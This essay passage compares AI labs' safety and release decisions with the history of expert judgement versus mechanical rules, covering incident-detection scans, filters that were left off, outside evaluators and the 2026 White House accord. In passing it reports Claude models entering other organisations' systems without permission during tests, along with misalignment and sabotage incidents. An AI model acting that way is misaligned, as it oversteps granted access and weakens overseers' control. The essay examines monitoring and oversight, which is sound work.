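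The scan found all four incidents again, but by the same calculation as for the 40 releases, four successes out of four are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a scan that misses just over half of all incidents. But here Anthropic could get more data by planting 100 realistic fake incidents among the transcripts. If the scan found every one, Anthropic could conclude that the miss rate for incidents of that kind was below about 3 per cent. This would also test the claim that Anthropic would detect at least one attempt, which is one step in the chain of claims about misalignment.

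Of the two passes, the search for web addresses is a mechanical rule. Claude's review is mechanical only if the procedure removes variation in its judgments, because a language model may judge the same transcript differently on two occasions, as Goldberg's psychologists might judge the same profile. Reviewing each flagged transcript several times and averaging the results would reduce this variation, but would take more computation across 9.2 million transcripts.

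A safety failure can go unnoticed because nobody checks a simple fact. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and that it revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Whether a filter ran on a conversation is a yes-or-no question, so a daily count of unfiltered conversations could have exposed the gap almost immediately, without expert judgement.

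People may disagree about what an incident means even when it is on record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, one of which concerns a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter said that the cybersecurity incidents were due to a misconfiguration and not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter. A rule should therefore predict something observers can agree on, such as whether the model entered a system without permission, and the model's motives should be discussed separately.

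Success on these smaller questions wouldn't prove that a method can foresee a catastrophe. A formula that predicts jailbreaks well might be useless for predicting whether a model will sabotage research. Likewise, a tester with an excellent record of finding jailbreaks has not shown any skill at forecasting sabotage.

### Judgement without a record

Without a validated rule for catastrophes, developers have to use judgement in some form. But the lack of a rule is not evidence that their judgement is accurate. The records researchers would need to build a formula are the same ones experts would need to learn from their mistakes. The students in Dana's study and many clinicians were confident without good reason. Safety staff may have better judgement than either group, but their confidence isn't evidence that they do.

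One method from clinical prediction doesn't need outcome data. Goldberg built equations from psychologists' own judgements, and the equations were more accurate than most of the psychologists. An AI developer could build such an equation for a judgement its staff make often, such as how serious an incident is. It could have staff rate several hundred incidents, fit an equation to the ratings, and investigate any case where a new rating differs greatly from the equation's.

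Labs have made far too few releases to apply this method to the release decision itself. The method also improves people's judgements only by making them more consistent, so it helps only if those judgements contain some truth to begin with. Goldberg could check whether they did by comparing them with the patients' actual diagnoses.

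## What the earlier cases predict for AI labs, checked against the record

Without outcome data, nobody can show that a rule would foresee AI catastrophes better than a lab's staff. But people accept or reject rules for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Many psychologists rejected accurate formulas, and army engineers adopted a ratio they could adjust in their favor. The behavior of these earlier professions may therefore help predict how AI labs behave, even where Meehl's findings about accuracy don't apply.

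### The cases side by side

| Group | How soon errors show | Outside scrutiny | What rules threaten | Who takes the blame | Rules adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychologists | Late or never | Weak, mostly from other psychologists | Standing, and some jobs | Usually nobody | Mostly not |
| Hiring managers | Late, and only for people they hired | Little | Credit and autonomy | The manager, though less if a rule chose | Tests, with frequent overrides |
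| Doctors | Varies | Courts, insurers and governments | Standing with patients and colleagues | The individual doctor | A few, plus many guidelines |
| Victorian actuaries | After decades | Parliament, which mostly deferred to them | Standing, and older firms' market | Rarely anyone at the time | No |
| Army engineers | After decades | Strong, from railways, power companies and rival agencies | Authority over projects | The agency | Yes, with flexible inputs |
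| Weather forecasters | Within days | Routine scoring by their employer | Standing, though they kept the last word | The forecaster, through the score | Yes, as guidance |
| AI developers | Minutes for a jailbreak, perhaps never for a catastrophe | Growing, mostly voluntary | Control over releases | The company, if the failure becomes public | For much of the testing, not for the verdict |

The army engineers and the weather forecasters relied on rules most, though the engineers waited decades for results and the forecasters waited a day or two. In both cases, somebody with power over the experts compared the experts' figures with others. Congress and the White House could prefer a rival agency's numbers, and the Weather Service scored its forecasters against the guidance. Parliament had power over the actuaries too, but it had no competing figures that it trusted more.

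This pattern could easily be a coincidence. Suppose coin tosses decided which of the six earlier groups adopted rules, and also gave each group a yes or no in the other four columns. Each of those columns would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching rule adoption exactly or being its exact opposite. The chance that at least one of the four would do so is 1 − (31/32)⁴, or about 12 per cent. The real chance of a misleading match is higher, because whoever fills in the table knows how the cases ended and can choose descriptions that fit.

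### Five predictions

| Prediction | Where it comes from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Labs will automate their tests but keep the final decision discretionary | Doctors and forensic examiners, who accept aids that leave them the last word | Supported |
| Rules will spread fastest where results arrive quickly | Weather forecasting | Supported, by one clear example |
| Labs will read unclear evidence in favour of release | The engineers' choice of discount rate | Supported for releases, contradicted for risk ratings |
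| Labs will keep no score of their own past judgements | Psychology clinics | Untested, since any score may be private |
| Rules will tighten when outsiders can check them | Army engineers and American accountants | Contradicted so far where outsiders only have access, untested where they have power |

Anyone making these predictions in late 2026 already knows much of what the labs have done, so "supported" means only that the labs' behaviour fits the prediction. The example for the second prediction is Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks, where each jailbreak either works or fails within minutes.

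Labs' discretion is easiest to see when similar scores lead to different decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it limited access to a group of partners and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did launch, was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. The two companies had no common cut-off, though both decisions may have been reasonable, since the models could differ in ways those tests miss.

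Mowshowitz thinks a leading lab would change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. He also thinks the lab would treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hadn't. He would rather companies kept to their thresholds, even when that has drawbacks, because the original idea was to agree in advance what would happen. Grove and Meehl's strict standard for overrides would allow the exceptions he considers justified, but a lab in a hurry to release a model will be tempted to relax it.

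Anthropic's Risk Reports at least include dated ratings. The company also changed an old rating for chemical and biological weapons to a worse one after it found that some filters had been off. That is more than most clinics did, but the company was only correcting an error that somebody happened to find. A proper score of its judgements would cover all of them, including those nobody had reason to question. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to publish such a score.

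### How labs read unclear evidence

The army engineers could often get a dam past the legal test by choosing a favourable discount rate. AI developers have made similar choices. Anthropic classed a score in the danger range as inconclusive, and followed up only on the survey answers that suggested more risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Each of these choices made it easier to release a model.

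Anthropic has also made choices that went the other way. In August 2026 it raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low", while acknowledging that its arguments probably still supported "very low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). It also held Claude Mythos 5 back from general release until it had stronger safeguards ready for Fable 5, the public version.

The higher rating had little effect on Anthropic, because it could still continue with a rating of "low." Holding back Mythos 5 was probably expensive, but the evidence was fairly clear, since its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious software flaws.

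When the evidence was unclear, Anthropic tended to add a precaution and release the model anyway. For example, it released Opus 4.6 with a sabotage report that its policy might not have required. This may be a sensible response to a small risk, but we would also expect it from a company that wanted to release the model and was looking for a way to justify doing so.

### Outside access without outside power

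In early 2023 METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, but for about a year after that it apparently got no early access to new models. Outside testing has since grown. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in May 2026 that its AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

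Anthropic's rules became looser over roughly the same period. Its early plans required a pause if a model passed certain tests, while its current policy relies on a strong argument. Outside access therefore did not bring tighter rules. It may have made looser rules easier to defend, because a company whose tests have saturated can point to the outsiders who read its arguments.

Some outside checks use fixed procedures. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Checklists can help a lot, as the standard form did in the British trial of computer-aided diagnosis. But OpenAI supplied the answers, and METR had to judge how far to rely on them.

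In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories set beforehand, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

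Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) had rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month earlier, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first promised the access. Gyges's objection was that Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but friendships can also affect judgement.

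METR has publicly and severely criticised Anthropic's evidence, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But in its reviews of the 2026 Risk Reports, it agreed each time that the overall risk was low. Anthropic may have been right, and there has been no catastrophe to suggest otherwise, so an outsider can't tell much from the agreement alone. If evaluators published their evidence and methods, as Cotra recommends, companies would find it harder to choose friendly evaluators.

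METR's researchers supply additional expert judgement. They have better access than other outsiders and different incentives from the company's staff, so their judgement may well be better. But none of their results automatically stops a release.

### The White House accord

Anthropic also linked METR's access to an accord that it signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to examine the findings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

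*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December they are to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

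The accord contains simple mechanical rules, such as a deadline for hiring an auditor, which anyone can check, but they apply to the process and not to the model. Canada similarly required life insurers to appoint a valuation actuary. An expert had to make the judgement, but the rule did not specify what the judgement should be.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm to examine everything, another could hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to look at a small part of them, and both would have kept the promise. The gap is real even though Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards.

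The internal standards due in January will be an early test of whether outside pressure leads to rules about safety itself. They could include a mechanical rule, such as a requirement that biological filters run on at least 99.9 per cent of conversations, or they could leave the matter to judgement by requiring only "adequate" filtering.

### Governments and the law

Governments have more power than METR, but they have not used it to set a public cut-off for releases. In August 2026 AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the US government review their most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so the public did not know its thresholds or which models it covered. A secret threshold could still bind a company, but outsiders could not challenge how it was set. The railways could attack the Corps's figures only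 because they could see how the engineers had calculated them.

The government's testers may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress have also asked questions, with limited success. After Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Rep. Casar's office wrote to ask again whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, because Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question.

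Laws in Europe and some American states create firmer duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. This threshold is a mechanical rule with an override, but it determines only which models the duties cover and does not assess whether they are safe.

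California's law on frontier models, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. The California law could encourage companies to write vague frameworks unless regulators also demand precise ones. Publishing an exact threshold makes it easier for a prosecutor to show that a company violated its framework, much as a doctor's note about an override can help a plaintiff.

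The prediction about outside checks may still come true. American accountants wrote their own standards partly to hold off a federal regulator. The Next Web similarly interprets AI companies' voluntary testing agreements as partly an effort to cooperate before the government compels them to. According to the White House accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. If the steps become law, we would expect more fixed rules based on Porter's account, whether or not they predict danger well.

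### Commercial speed

A simpler explanation for all this is competition between AI companies. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from several months previously. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in.

Suppose testers have a 1 in 8 chance each week of discovering a particular dangerous ability. Over 26 weeks, their chance of finding it is 1 − (7/8)²⁶, or about 97 per cent. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. If automation lets testers do four weeks' work in one, their chance in a single week rises from 12.5 per cent to about 41 per cent, which is still far below the 97 per cent they would have had in 26 weeks without it.

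Commercial pressure can explain both why labs automate tests, which saves time, and why they keep the final decision flexible, which lets them avoid delays. Professional pride explains only the flexibility. Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they too now got days with a model instead of weeks, so short testing periods were not a temporary problem at one company.

But companies have also slowed down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026. According to the letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic introduced new practices for outside partners' cybersecurity tests, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

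These steps are consistent with the commercial explanation, because another public incident could cost a company more than a delay. But if both haste and caution count as evidence of commercial pressure, no evidence could disprove the explanation. Testing it requires a case it would not predict, such as a company giving up sales before any public incident. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview comes closest. Critics who think the company exaggerated the danger could call the decision good publicity, though the lost sales would have made that publicity expensive.

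### Pride or speed?

The two explanations make different predictions only when good scores favour a launch and the staff are uneasy:

| | Good scores, uneasy staff | Worrying scores, reassuring staff |
|---|---|---|
| If professional identity decides | Trust the staff and delay | Trust the staff and release |
| If commercial pressure decides | Trust the scores and release | Trust the staff and release |
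| What happened | OpenAI released the GPT-4o update | Anthropic released Opus 4.6 |

Anthropic's reliance on its staff survey fits both explanations, but OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o fits only commercial pressure. The pattern across two OpenAI decisions also fits only commercial pressure. In April 2025 the company gave more weight to good scores and users' reactions than to its testers' unease, and in August 2026 it gave more weight to experiments with live users than to worse scores on self-harm tests. It followed a different combination of evidence in each case, but the evidence it followed favoured release both times.

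OpenAI may have had a better reason, though. In both cases it gave great weight to evidence from live users, which it may sincerely consider the best guide to how a model behaves. To tell whether that belief or commercial pressure explains its decisions, we would need a case where live users reacted badly but the model did well on every other test.

The GPT-4o case is also a weak test of the professional identity explanation, because the testers did not make the decision. A clinician who distrusts a formula can ignore it, but OpenAI's testers had to persuade the people in charge. They may have been as attached to their own judgement as any psychologist and still have been overruled by managers who wanted the launch. Pride could then explain the testers' attitude to metrics even if the company acted because of commercial pressure.

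Overall, the documented decisions fit commercial pressure somewhat better than professional identity, but they come from only two companies and are not a random sample. Suppose a lab's scores and staff disagree about 20 updates, and the lab releases 10 and delays 10. If 4 of the releases go badly enough to become public, and the lab mentions only 1 of the delays, outsiders will know of five cases, and 80 per cent of them will be releases, though the true share is half.

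Evaluators with employee-like access could correct this without revealing secrets. They could count how often a company's staff disagreed with its evaluation scores about a release, and how often the company then went ahead. They would need to include delayed releases, which few outsiders currently hear about.
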